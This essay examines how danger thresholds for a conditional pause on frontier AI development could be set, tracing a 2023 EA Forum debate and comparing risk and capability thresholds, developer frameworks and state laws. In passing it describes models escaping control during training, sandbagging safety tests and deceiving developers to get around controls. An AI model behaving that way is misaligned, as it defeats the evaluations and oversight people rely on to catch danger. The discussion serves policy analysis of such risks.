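# The danger threshold in a conditional pause on AI development

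## The conditional pause and the objection to its danger threshold

A conditional pause is a rule that lets companies keep building more capable AI systems until one shows a specified sign of danger. They must then stop until they have shown that the risk is under control. An unconditional pause applies immediately, or to every system above a fixed size, regardless of what is known about any particular system. The danger threshold is the level at which a conditional pause treats a system as very dangerous. Much of the disagreement over conditional pauses is about whether anyone can set that threshold correctly.

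Proposals of this kind apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Legal definitions of "frontier" often go by a model's size rather than its abilities. In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander (2023) gave the example of any model that took more training compute than GPT-4, the OpenAI model that led the field that year. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to make a model. A company can calculate it before training starts, but it is much harder to predict what the finished model will be able to do. Developers measure a model's abilities with tests called evaluations. The easiest to run are exam questions in a subject such as virology. The most informative would be an experiment in which one group of novices attempts a dangerous task with the model's help and a second group attempts it without, but nobody can run that experiment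 in full for weapons.

The word "pause" can refer to measures of very different scope. Holden Karnofsky's *We're not ready* (2023) describes a very broad pause, covering general improvements in AI beyond the state of the art, the manufacture of more of the chips most useful for large training runs, and new algorithms that would contribute much to such improvements. A narrow pause can be a single company delaying the training of its next model.

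Karnofsky had helped to develop a related idea, the if-then commitment, and defined it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The developer promises that if a model has capability X, "risk mitigations Y must be in place", and that it will delay releasing the model or developing it further if it needs time to meet that condition. In Karnofsky's example, which concerns weapons of mass destruction, capability X (he calls it a tripwire) is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education but no deep expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months. With the model's advice, they have a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user reliably fails to get the advice. It must also guard the model's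 weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so well that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone with a copy can remove the model's refusals. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it.

A company that has its protections ready in time never has to stop under such a promise. A conditional pause is the same arrangement, but it emphasizes the stop. Development halts by default when the dangerous capability appears and resumes once the protections are in place. Campaigners have also used the phrase differently. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* reprints David Krueger's proposal that company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, with an international pause to follow. The condition there seems to be that rivals stop too. In what follows, the condition is always a finding about an AI system.

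### The post of September 2023

In the spring of 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. That September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but Alexander reported that the organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month pause. Most people expected the companies to need that long to prepare their next big models anyway. The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* includes "Aim for conditional pauses", dated 25 September and written under the name AnonResearcherMajorAILab.

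The author compared five courses by how good each would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it was. The first is full speed, with safety tests only where they do not slow the work. The author thought this would drastically raise the risk of human extinction or something comparable. The second is iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, watching for harm, fixing what goes wrong and withdrawing a system if necessary. The third is the conditional pause. The fourth is a temporary unconditional pause, a ban on models above some amount of compute. The fifth is a permanent ban on progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do whatever people can do.

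The author would have ranked a permanent ban first, either alone or alongside one tightly controlled government project to build safe AGI, but set it aside because hardly anyone thought it was achievable. That left the conditional pause as the top choice. A temporary ban ranked clearly lower, and possibly below iterative deployment, partly because a fixed compute limit becomes less effective over time. The author used estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 2.5 each year, and that better hardware cuts the price of compute by a factor of 1.32. Together, these make a given ability about 3.3 times cheaper each year, so the limit has to fall roughly tenfold every two years to prevent the same danger. The author expected that eventually either governments would replace the ban or someone would defy it.

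Several reasons for preferring a conditional pause depend on its starting later. Safety researchers would have stronger models to study, and society would have more practice with models in real use. The author also thought, with much uncertainty, that the pause would last longer because clearer evidence of danger would strengthen the will to stop. A reader replied that the commercial cost of stopping would also rise, perhaps faster, and the author agreed that the post should have mentioned this. The other reasons are political. Nobody has to give up anything they are already doing, and opposition should shrink as the condition becomes "more obviously tied to harm". That prediction about opinion needs its own evidence.

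The author took seriously two worries about the conditional pause. One is overhang, in which chips and ideas keep improving while the big training runs are stopped, so that progress leaps when they resume. The other is that less careful competitors catch up. Both seemed less bad to the author than carrying on with a model that looked as if it might be very dangerous. The author also granted that the unconditional pause is easier to explain to a public that will listen to "about five words", easier to put into law, harder to game, and less likely to come too late.

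The author responded to that last concession by arguing that one can choose a condition strict enough to make the risk tiny, and the post gives two. Both borrow from ARC Evals, a group (since renamed METR) that was then testing whether models could replicate autonomously, which means copying themselves to new computers and keeping themselves running there without human help. Under the first condition, a company pauses when its model can do 80% of the subtasks of autonomous replication with 80% reliability. If there were ten subtasks, a model would meet the condition by doing eight of them, each in at least eight attempts out of ten. Such a model would still be some way from replicating autonomously. Even a model that could do all ten at that rate would complete the whole chain only about one time in nine, if every step had to succeed on the first try and the failures were independent. Real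 agents can try again, so the true distance is smaller and harder to quantify.

The second condition was to pause once a model passes at least ten of ARC Evals' twelve tasks. In a footnote, the author called this a poor rule, offered only to show that a threshold could be tied to danger and still leave very little chance of pausing too late, "unless you believe in really fast takeoff", meaning a sudden leap in ability. Whether later models have crossed either threshold depends on their test results and how far those results can be trusted.

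### The objection and the replies

One commenter on the post objected to the principle that if an AI system would be very dangerous, nobody should build it, calling it a recipe for disaster. The commenter asked how anyone could reliably judge beforehand what counts as "very dangerous". A small error could mean that a system classed as "potentially dangerous", and so allowed, turned out to be very dangerous. The commenter argued that the harm might also come before there was a finished system to classify, because a model in training might develop its own aims, realise that it was in training, and escape the laboratory's control.

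The author sarcastically agreed that nobody can do it, and said that nobody should therefore call for a pause on systems above GPT-4 either, because nobody can reliably calibrate that those systems would be plausibly very dangerous. The underlying argument is serious. A ban on systems above GPT-4 also draws a line beyond which systems are considered too dangerous to build, so if ignorance makes such lines worthless, it makes this one worthless too.

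The author marked the sarcasm only afterwards, so the reader took the sentence at face value and reversed its argument. The reader held that the world should stop at GPT-4 because nobody can reliably establish that stronger systems would *not* be very dangerous, and threats of extinction call for abundant precaution. The dispute had now shifted from whether "very dangerous" can be measured well to what to do when the measurement is poor. The reader wanted what amounts to a rule-out standard, which treats a system as over the line unless the evidence shows that it is not. The parity argument does not answer this view, since someone who holds it can admit that the GPT-4 line is a guess and defend it as a guess on the safe side.

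So the author switched to arguing that the ignorance was not so deep. Evaluators were "pretty good" at judging models of GPT-4's level, those models did not seem able to replicate autonomously, and the author saw no reason for that to change with a hypothetical GPT-4.5. The author admitted that the evidence was flawed, because ARC's testers had not been allowed to fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on the task), and that better evaluations were possible. Anyone who still demanded more reliability was, in the author's view, falling for a version of Pascal's mugging, the puzzle in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss dictates every decision. The author added that they could think of no machine-learning expert who would agree with the reader, though this is better evidence about opinion in 2023 than about the models.

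The reader replied that a 1% chance of a leak from the next generation would be enough reason not to build it, and that 1% is not minute. The reader also pointed out that people were attaching plug-ins and planning tools to models, which could make a system more capable than the model had seemed when tested alone, and asked whether someone who worked for a large AI company could be impartial. The author complained that every comment so far had misread something in the post, and left the conversation. In a last comment, the reader summed up the author's position as building the system to find out whether it is dangerous. Neither of them settled how much weight a 1% chance deserves, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

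Other readers questioned the same point. One, who wanted a blanket ban on very large models until regulators were in place, doubted that anybody could write a clear criterion for "too high risk of doom", because the answer involves value judgements and nobody understands how capabilities arise. Better science might solve the second problem, but a legislature would still have to decide how much risk is too much. The author again replied that a size limit is also such a criterion, and that the ARC tasks, though weak, were a better one.

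Another reader, who expected progress from useful assistant to superhuman system to be very quick, agreed that it makes sense to pause at the latest moment that is still safe, but did not see why that moment had not already come. The author replied that a conditional pause could fail in two ways even if companies obeyed it. A model could escape during training or testing, or it could sandbag, deliberately doing badly in the tests. The author thought both were beyond human ability, and that the chance of a model managing either before it could pass ten of the twelve ARC tasks was "negligible". The reader added that the test could work and the pause still come too late, because another laboratory, or hobbyists tinkering with older models, might soon reach the same ability with less compute. The author proposed to keep testing the strongest existing models throughout a pause and to withdraw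 any that tinkering had pushed past the threshold, which would also rule out publishing their weights. An unconditional pause appealed to this reader because it has the largest safety margin available.

A signed version of the objection appeared on 12 October in Colbourn (2023). *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high* argued that the danger was already plain enough to stop at once, and criticised conditional pauses for relying on someone to predict when dangerous AI will arrive or to notice AI that is "near-dangerous". Alexander was far less alarmed but saw the same weakness. He classed the conditional pause post with what he called the surgical pause, a stop just before dangerous AI arrives, and wrote that the obvious problem is that people might not know when they are on the verge of it. According to him, supporters proposed to deal with this by being very conservative about the timing.

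### Two meanings of "in advance"

Before any system reaches the danger threshold, a regulator can specify in law which result on which test will stop development. Alternatively, a regulator can try to predict, before a company trains a system, whether that system will be dangerous. A drink-driving law takes the first approach, since it sets an alcohol limit without predicting which drivers will exceed it.

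The post proposes that evaluators judge a model after its training, on the grounds that requiring proof of safety beforehand would either amount to an unconditional pause or lead companies to lie. Much of the objection is aimed at a judgment made before training. Readers who fear that officials will call a system only "potentially dangerous", and so let a company build it, are assuming that the verdict comes before the system exists. The post's wording encourages this confusion, because "If an AI system would be very dangerous, don't build it" refers to a future system, whereas under the proposed rule companies build the system and then test it.

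The distinction does not resolve the fear of harm during training, because a test at the end cannot prevent a model from escaping partway through. Developers can also test the model at intervals during training, which shortens but does not eliminate the periods when it goes untested.

A conditional pause also requires some prediction. Suppose a model passes three of the twelve tasks and its developer, well under the line, begins training a larger one. Letting the developer proceed relies on a guess that the larger model will not pass eleven. If it does, the test will show this only after the company already has a model far over the line. The line therefore needs to be low enough that one ordinary step of development does not take a system from below it into real danger. The post allows only "some room for error" for this. Karnofsky's Carnegie primer describes a "buffer", meaning that the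 developer acts when tests suggest the tripwire is near, without waiting until it is clearly crossed. Under Google DeepMind's framework of that period, as the primer quotes it, if a model set off an early-warning test before its protections were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, or add other safeguards such as more precise tests.

Setting the danger threshold in advance is also hard, because someone has to decide which abilities are dangerous before anyone has seen a system that has them. Karnofsky conceded that the commitments of 2024 might later look ill-conceived, and that the worst risks might be ones nobody had thought of. It helps somewhat that several threats require the same protections. Strong security for a model's weights, for example, is useful whether a thief wants help with a pathogen or a cyberattack.

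### The parts of the rule

"Pause when it gets dangerous" is too vague to follow. Turning it into a rule means settling six questions. The table compares the 2023 post and Karnofsky's weapons example on each.

| Part | Autonomous replication (2023 post) | Weapons advice (Carnegie Endowment) |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Ability to copy itself and keep running without help | Ability to coach a non-expert through making and releasing a weapon |
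| Cut-off | 80% of subtasks at 80% reliability | A substantial chance that the person succeeds, for instance above 10% |
| Test | Relatively standardised evaluations, after training | Anything from exam questions to laboratory trials with a harmless substitute |
| Margin | "Some room for error", with no figure | Act when tests suggest the capability is near |
| Response | The developer stops improving capabilities | No release or storage without protections; probably a halt to development at the first warning signs |
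| Condition for resuming | Enough evidence that the risk will not arise | Users reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists are highly unlikely to get the weights |

Both examples measure an ability as a proxy for harm. According to the post, it is much easier to tell whether people can misuse a system than whether the system itself has bad aims. Neither example tests the system's aims. A rule based on ability assumes the worst about the system's aims, or about its users, until the developer has shown that its protections work.

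The cut-off and the test are also separate choices, though people often confuse them. The 10% in Karnofsky's example describes what would happen to a would-be attacker in the real world. An examiner can't observe that directly and sees only a score on biology questions. If the questions are strictly easier than the real task, a low score is good evidence that the model is below the cut-off, but a high score doesn't settle whether it is above it.

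The post does not say who else must stop when one company's model crosses the danger threshold. In a scheme that Alaga and Schuett published in 2023, as Chen summarises it, a developer whose model fails its evaluations pauses training and deployment, restricts access to similar models and delays related research. Other developers hear of the result and pause similar work. In a comment on Colbourn's post, evhub, who wanted governments to enforce rules of this type, presumed that only the offending company would have to stop. Another commenter, Akash, thought that might be enough for a model that was good at hacking, but asked what should happen if the model showed signs of being able to take power from people while three to ten other companies were a few months behind.

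A conditional pause also needs a threshold for ending. In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky would let work resume once it was clear how to go some distance further with negligible catastrophic risk, and would stop it again before the risk became more than negligible. Another pause might follow soon after the first. He thought it plausible that the right total time spent paused or taking small steps between pauses would be decades or more.

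## Deriving a danger threshold from a level of harm

In Karnofsky's weapons example, a model crosses the danger threshold when a novice has roughly a 10% chance of success with its help. He offered the figure as an illustration. Defending it would require showing that harm becomes intolerable at about that point. To attempt this, one chooses a harm and decides what yearly probability of it is tolerable. One then builds a risk model, a chain of estimates that leads from what an AI system can do to the harm, and works back along it to find the level of ability at which the probability exceeds the limit.

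*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets out this procedure for companies and regulators. The chosen harm and its tolerable probability make up a risk threshold, for instance "no more than a one in a thousand chance per year of an attack that kills 10,000 people". The ability that the calculation arrives at is a capability threshold. The paper recommends that companies use the risk threshold to help set the capability threshold, and then rely mainly on the capability threshold when deciding whether to train or release a model. In the 2023 argument on the EA Forum, the reader who would not accept a 1% chance of a leak was stating a risk threshold, while the author's ten tasks out of twelve were a capability threshold, and neither offered a chain of estimates to connect the two.

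### How much harm counts

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines "severe harm" as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets a much lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

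New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repealed the act's original article and added this definition. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

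The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI identifies systemic risks by the kind of danger. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) lists the four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. As Koessler and colleagues point out, the AI Act, which the Code supplements, requires risk measures that take severity and probability into account. That requirement doesn't specify a figure for either.

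In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looked for threats with a "nontrivial" likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a "substantial" likelihood of more than $10 billion. The two thresholds imply the same expected damage if "substantial" means about ten times as likely as "nontrivial". At the most severe end, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The company addresses California's figures in separate compliance documents.

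| Source | Amount of harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| California Legislature | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" |
| New York State Senate | Same as California | Same as California |
| Karnofsky | Over $10 billion, or over $100 billion | "Substantial" for the smaller sum, "nontrivial" for the larger |
| OpenAI | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | A "meaningful" increase in risk |
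| Anthropic | Existential threats, destabilised global systems | No figure |
| EU Code of Practice | Four kinds of risk, listed without amounts | No figure |

A poisoning that killed 500 people would count as a catastrophe in California and New York but not as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, though the company says its safeguards also address many smaller harms. The dollar thresholds in the two definitions differ by a factor of at least 200. None of these numbers comes from a published calculation. An earlier version of the California bill, described in a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, set the human toll at more than 100 people. The final law halved that number and kept the $1 billion threshold.

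The two state laws also count harm only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user. If a gang closely supervises a model while it runs their cyberattack, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. Each large developer sets its own thresholds for capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, must publish how it defines them, and decides for itself how probable a "material" risk is.

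### How probable is too probable

According to Koessler and colleagues, many regulators in other industries limit any one person's risk of death to one in a million per year. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Britain's Health and Safety Commission, setting limits for the transport of dangerous substances, ruled out probabilities above one in 10,000 and accepted those below one in a million. The Swiss environment office, setting limits for tunnels and fixed installations, ruled out probabilities above one in a billion.

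Some of the spread arises because regulators treat one large accident as worse than many small ones that kill as many people in total. The Dutch nuclear limit falls with the square of the death toll, so an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times less likely. But most regulators appear to have copied what other regulators chose. Few systematically compared costs and benefits, which Koessler and colleagues think may be necessary for AI because its benefits are unlike those of any other industry. Karnofsky states the principle behind such a comparison, which is that protections should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications.

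A limit also needs a scope, meaning which hazards and companies it covers. American regulators used to allow rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the previous total of 90. An AI regulator that set a limit for biological attacks alone would need to decide what share of the total tolerable risk to allot to them, and how to divide that share among several companies.

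A threshold also depends on what a model is compared with. People already attempt cyberattacks and poisonings without AI, so Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that AI adds. They would measure this addition in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They leave open whether the comparison should be with a world that has no AI or with one that has today's models. Comparing each new model with the one before it would let risk accumulate. If each may add 0.3 percentage points to the yearly risk, ten releases can add three points without any of them breaking the rule. OpenAI avoids this for biological weapons by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

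### From an ability to a yearly toll

The third step, modelling the path from ability to harm, has advanced most since 2024. Murray and colleagues at the research group SaferAI developed a method that multiplies four quantities: the number of people or groups who would try an attack, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that every step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. Analysts first estimate each quantity for a world without AI, using historical rates and case studies. They then ask experts to suppose that a certain benchmark task is the hardest one a model can do more than nine times in ten, and to estimate each quantity if attackers had that model. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a curve relating test performance to risk. A computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges to give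 a distribution of yearly damage. A regulator could use such a curve to find the score at which expected damage passes a limit.

Building one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who know both AI and the field in question, and such experts are rare. To check that their reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues gave one cybersecurity expert twelve baseline probabilities, including three they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging for baseline figures in cybersecurity, but it comes from one person, and nobody can run the same check on estimates for future models.

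The fullest published conversion for biological weapons is in Righetti (2025), *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which covers epidemics started deliberately by lone attackers or very small groups. Righetti's capability threshold has two conditions. AI must raise the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points in a controlled trial, and an expert panel must judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. Righetti estimates that if AI crossed this threshold and nobody took countermeasures, the yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the additional deaths at about $100 billion. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the estimates. Their median estimates were that the probability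 would rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

The central estimates agree fairly well, but the ranges are very wide. Righetti's 90% range for the probability runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to 13% with AI. The upper end of the range without AI is therefore above the central estimate with AI.

Righetti concludes that crossing the threshold would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but this depends on how one reads the definition. Righetti compares it with an average of 12,000 extra deaths a year, which comes from a small chance of an epidemic that might kill millions. OpenAI's wording describes the outcome itself. On that reading, every such epidemic is severe harm, with or without AI, and the question is whether a rise in its probability from 0.15% to 1.0% is "meaningful". OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how large a rise must be to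 count as meaningful.

A model could also be under a limit on expected deaths by the median estimate but over it by the mean. Righetti's figure of 14,000 deaths is the median of the simulated estimates, which have a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. Because the estimates are skewed toward high values, their mean is much higher. If they follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for skewed quantities, the mean is roughly three to six times the median, depending on which end of the range is used to fit the curve.

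### An example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. They describe an unspecified type of attack that kills many people.

| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year, worldwide | 2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds without AI | 0.1% |
| Deaths per successful attack | 50,000 |
| Most that AI may add to the yearly probability of a successful attack | 0.4 percentage points |

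Without AI, the yearly probability of a successful attack is 2 × 0.1%, or 0.2%. That is one attack every 500 years on average, or 100 expected deaths a year. Now suppose that a model multiplies an attempt's chance of success by *u*, the uplift. If *N* is the number of attempts and *p* is the chance of success without AI, the model adds *N* × *p* × (*u* − 1) to the yearly probability. Setting this equal to the limit *L* and solving gives the cut-off:

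*u* = 1 + *L* / (*N* × *p*) = 1 + 0.4% / 0.2% = 3

So the danger threshold is a threefold uplift, at which an attempt succeeds 0.3% of the time and AI adds 200 expected deaths a year.

Nobody knows the number of attempts or their chance of success very well. Suppose each could be four times lower or higher than the first guess, which is a narrow range compared with Righetti's estimates. The next table shows the uplift at which a model reaches the same limit.

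| Chance of success without AI | 0.5 attempts a year | 2 attempts a year | 8 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025% | 33 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.4% | 3 | 1.5 | 1.125 |

At one extreme, a model has to make attackers 33 times as likely to succeed before development must stop, while at the other, an increase of one eighth in their chance of success is enough. The limit on harm is the same throughout, so two regulators who agreed entirely about values could still set very different danger thresholds.

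Stating the threshold as an addition to the chance of success removes one source of error, because the permitted addition is *L* / *N*, or 0.2 percentage points, whatever the chance of success was before AI. The permitted addition still depends on the number of attempts, falling from 0.8 points at one attempt every two years to 0.05 points at eight a year. It is also too small to observe. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 0.3% success rate from a 0.1% rate would take a trial with about 7,800 people in each group. Evaluators therefore have to measure success at some easier part of the task and estimate the chance of success at the remaining steps.

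The cut-off also depends on how many people an attack would kill and how many attacks are attempted. A regulator might prefer to limit expected deaths to the same 200 extra per year. The cut-off would then rise to a 21-fold uplift if an attack killed 5,000 people instead of 50,000, and fall to 1.2-fold if it killed 500,000. The number of attempts may depend on the model, since people are more likely to try something that works. If attempts doubled to four a year once a capable model was available, the cut-off would drop from 3 to 1.5. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out this link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

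The invented limit is also very lax by industrial standards. It lets AI raise the annual probability of an attack that kills 50,000 people by four in a thousand, whereas the loosest limit that Koessler and colleagues found for accidents that kill 1,000 people was one in a million. Substituting one in a million gives a cut-off of 1.0005, which any detectable uplift would exceed. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because industrial limits usually cover one site or one activity in one country, and a widely used AI model affects the whole world. Even so, anyone who wants AI to be as safe as a chemical plant, and who thinks that models already give attackers some real help, is in effect supporting an immediate pause.

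A comparison of costs and benefits, however, weighs against a pause at this threshold. At the value per life implied by Righetti's figures, about $8 million, 200 expected deaths a year amount to a loss of roughly $1.7 billion a year. A halt to frontier development could easily cost more than that. To justify a pause at this threshold on Karnofsky's principle, one would need to expect far greater harm, give extra weight to very large disasters, or find protections that cost much less than stopping.

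### Why developers state abilities

Developers' actual thresholds show few signs of being calculated this way. OpenAI sets its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons at the point where a model can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables" people with basic technical training to create known threats. The definition relies on the words "meaningful" and "enables" where a derivation would use a tolerable probability and a risk model. A higher threshold, called Critical, applies even while a model is in development.

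Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds are better in principle. A risk threshold concerns the harm people care about, and it lets a company treat cyberattacks and pathogens consistently by measuring both in deaths or dollars. Committing to a number also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it took was acceptable. Their main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know who might want to misuse them. A test of ability is much less uncertain than an estimate of risk, so for now Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

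They also warn about incentives. A company that must stop when its estimate passes 0.4% has a reason to produce an estimate of 0.3%, and the guesswork in the chain makes this easy. One remedy is to have separate assessors estimate separate steps, so that nobody can control the final estimate. The temptation remains under capability thresholds, but some of it shifts to when the company sets the threshold.

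The newer modelling has made the disagreements easier to see but has not yet resolved them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the SaferAI method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated that the AI systems of the time already added to the risk in seven of them. For one scenario, they asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate uplift. The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities of success, and their estimates spread further apart as the benchmark task became harder. This makes a danger threshold harder to set, because it belongs among the hardest tasks, at abilities that models do not yet have. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

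Uplift is also difficult to measure in biology, according to experts whose views the Federation of American Scientists (2026) collected, because biological data are variable and hands-on laboratory skill plays a role. They added that credible baselines are hard to set. In July 2026, after almost three years of working with capability thresholds, Anthropic wrote that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a model had passed a risk threshold. The company can describe the abilities that worry it but cannot say beforehand which test results would show that a model has them, and so it concedes a good part of the objection from 2023. It now recommends that developers make a strong case for safety at each threshold, in whatever form fits the evidence.

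Relying on abilities also has a drawback, because the same ability does not always carry the same risk. If the number of would-be attackers quadruples, or a new vaccine cuts the deaths per attack, the correct threshold changes even if the models stay the same. Even a carefully derived capability threshold therefore has to be derived again as conditions change. Thresholds set without any derivation may also be too strict. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was.

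### What aviation and nuclear regulators know

The US Federal Aviation Administration wants failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely to occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to one event in 114,155 years of continuous flight. No manufacturer can test an aircraft for that long, but engineers can calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, which they can measure on test benches and in aircraft already in service. If a control system fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup fails once in 10,000, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

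Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between such limits, British practice requires an operator to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. American nuclear regulators use numerical safety goals to help decide whether plants need new safety requirements. This is the nearest precedent for turning a risk threshold into a capability threshold. Nuclear analysts also rely on expert judgment where failures are rare, and SaferAI borrowed its structured method of questioning experts partly from them. But the nuclear experts are judging pumps, valves and operators whose behaviour they have observed for decades.

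AI has no comparable list of parts with known failure rates. Nobody can give a failure rate for a model's refusals as an engineer can for a valve, because attackers study the refusals and share whatever gets past them. The same trick may also defeat two safeguards in one model, in which case multiplying their failure rates underestimates the chance that both fail. Designs change so fast that evidence from a careful experiment on one model may soon be out of date.

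Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk, but the limit is weak. Fifty years without an event rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 6% a year. Ruling out rates above the 0.2% in the invented example would take 1,500 years without an event. Loss of control has no baseline rate for a model to multiply, because no AI system could escape before AI systems existed. The uplift formula therefore does not apply, and an analyst has to estimate the whole probability from scratch. The threshold in the 2023 post, autonomous replication, is a case of this kind.

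Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, and new state laws require some of this reporting. California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's requires it within 72 hours, with anonymised public summaries every year from 2028. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Such reports could eventually show how often the early steps of a disaster occur. But even a very good record would establish only how large the risk is, and regulators with excellent data still differ by a factor of 100,000 over how much risk to accept.

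### Which abilities get a line

A developer cannot derive thresholds for every conceivable ability, so it needs a way to choose. Karnofsky proposes five criteria for a tripwire:

- It has a plausible threat model, meaning a believable account of how the ability would put society at greater risk.
- Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult protections. If the protections are cheap, developers should simply adopt them.
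- Without those protections, the damage could reach the sums in the earlier table, even after society has responded to the first incidents.
- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test of the ability that anyone could run in practice.
- The ability might emerge relatively soon.

The third criterion excludes many capabilities, and Karnofsky gives fraud as an example. A model might be very useful to fraudsters, but banks would see the first wave of fraud and strengthen their defences before the losses became enormous. His six candidate capabilities include advising a non-expert on chemical or biological weapons, greatly strengthening a mid-sized state's cyber operations, and automating AI research.

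OpenAI also uses five criteria to decide which areas of ability become Tracked Categories, which have thresholds and required safeguards. The risk must be plausible, with an identifiable causal path to severe harm. It must be measurable, severe, and "net new", meaning that people could not bring about the same outcome with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. The three Tracked Categories in the 2025 framework are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

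The two lists have much in common, but OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that can be measured. Autonomous replication, like nuclear and radiological weapons, is only a Research Category at OpenAI, an area that the company studies without having set a threshold for it. A pause rule that relied on the Tracked Categories alone would therefore not stop development over a danger that nobody has worked out how to measure, however bad it might be.

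Thresholds exist for AI self-improvement, but nobody could derive them from a number of deaths. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it is as useful as giving every researcher at the company a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. The fear is that new dangers would appear faster than people could assess them, which can't be measured in deaths per year.

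Karnofsky expects judgment calls about likelihood and risk tolerance to play a large part however much the modelling improves. He proposes limit evals as a fallback for when the modelling is inadequate. In one such test, a model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability, because the real world is harder than a controlled test. But no practical test would remain that could show it lacked the ability, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has crossed the threshold.

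## How well tests show which side of the line a model is on

Someone must decide which side of the danger threshold a limit eval's score puts the model on. OpenAI first runs a set of automated tests on every new frontier model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that the company chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous capability. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can find that the model has crossed the line, find that it has not, or ask for slower, more thorough evaluation, such as laboratory studies or long sessions with outside experts. The committee does not have to accept a high score as proof that the model has crossed the line, and it also considers how sound the test was. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

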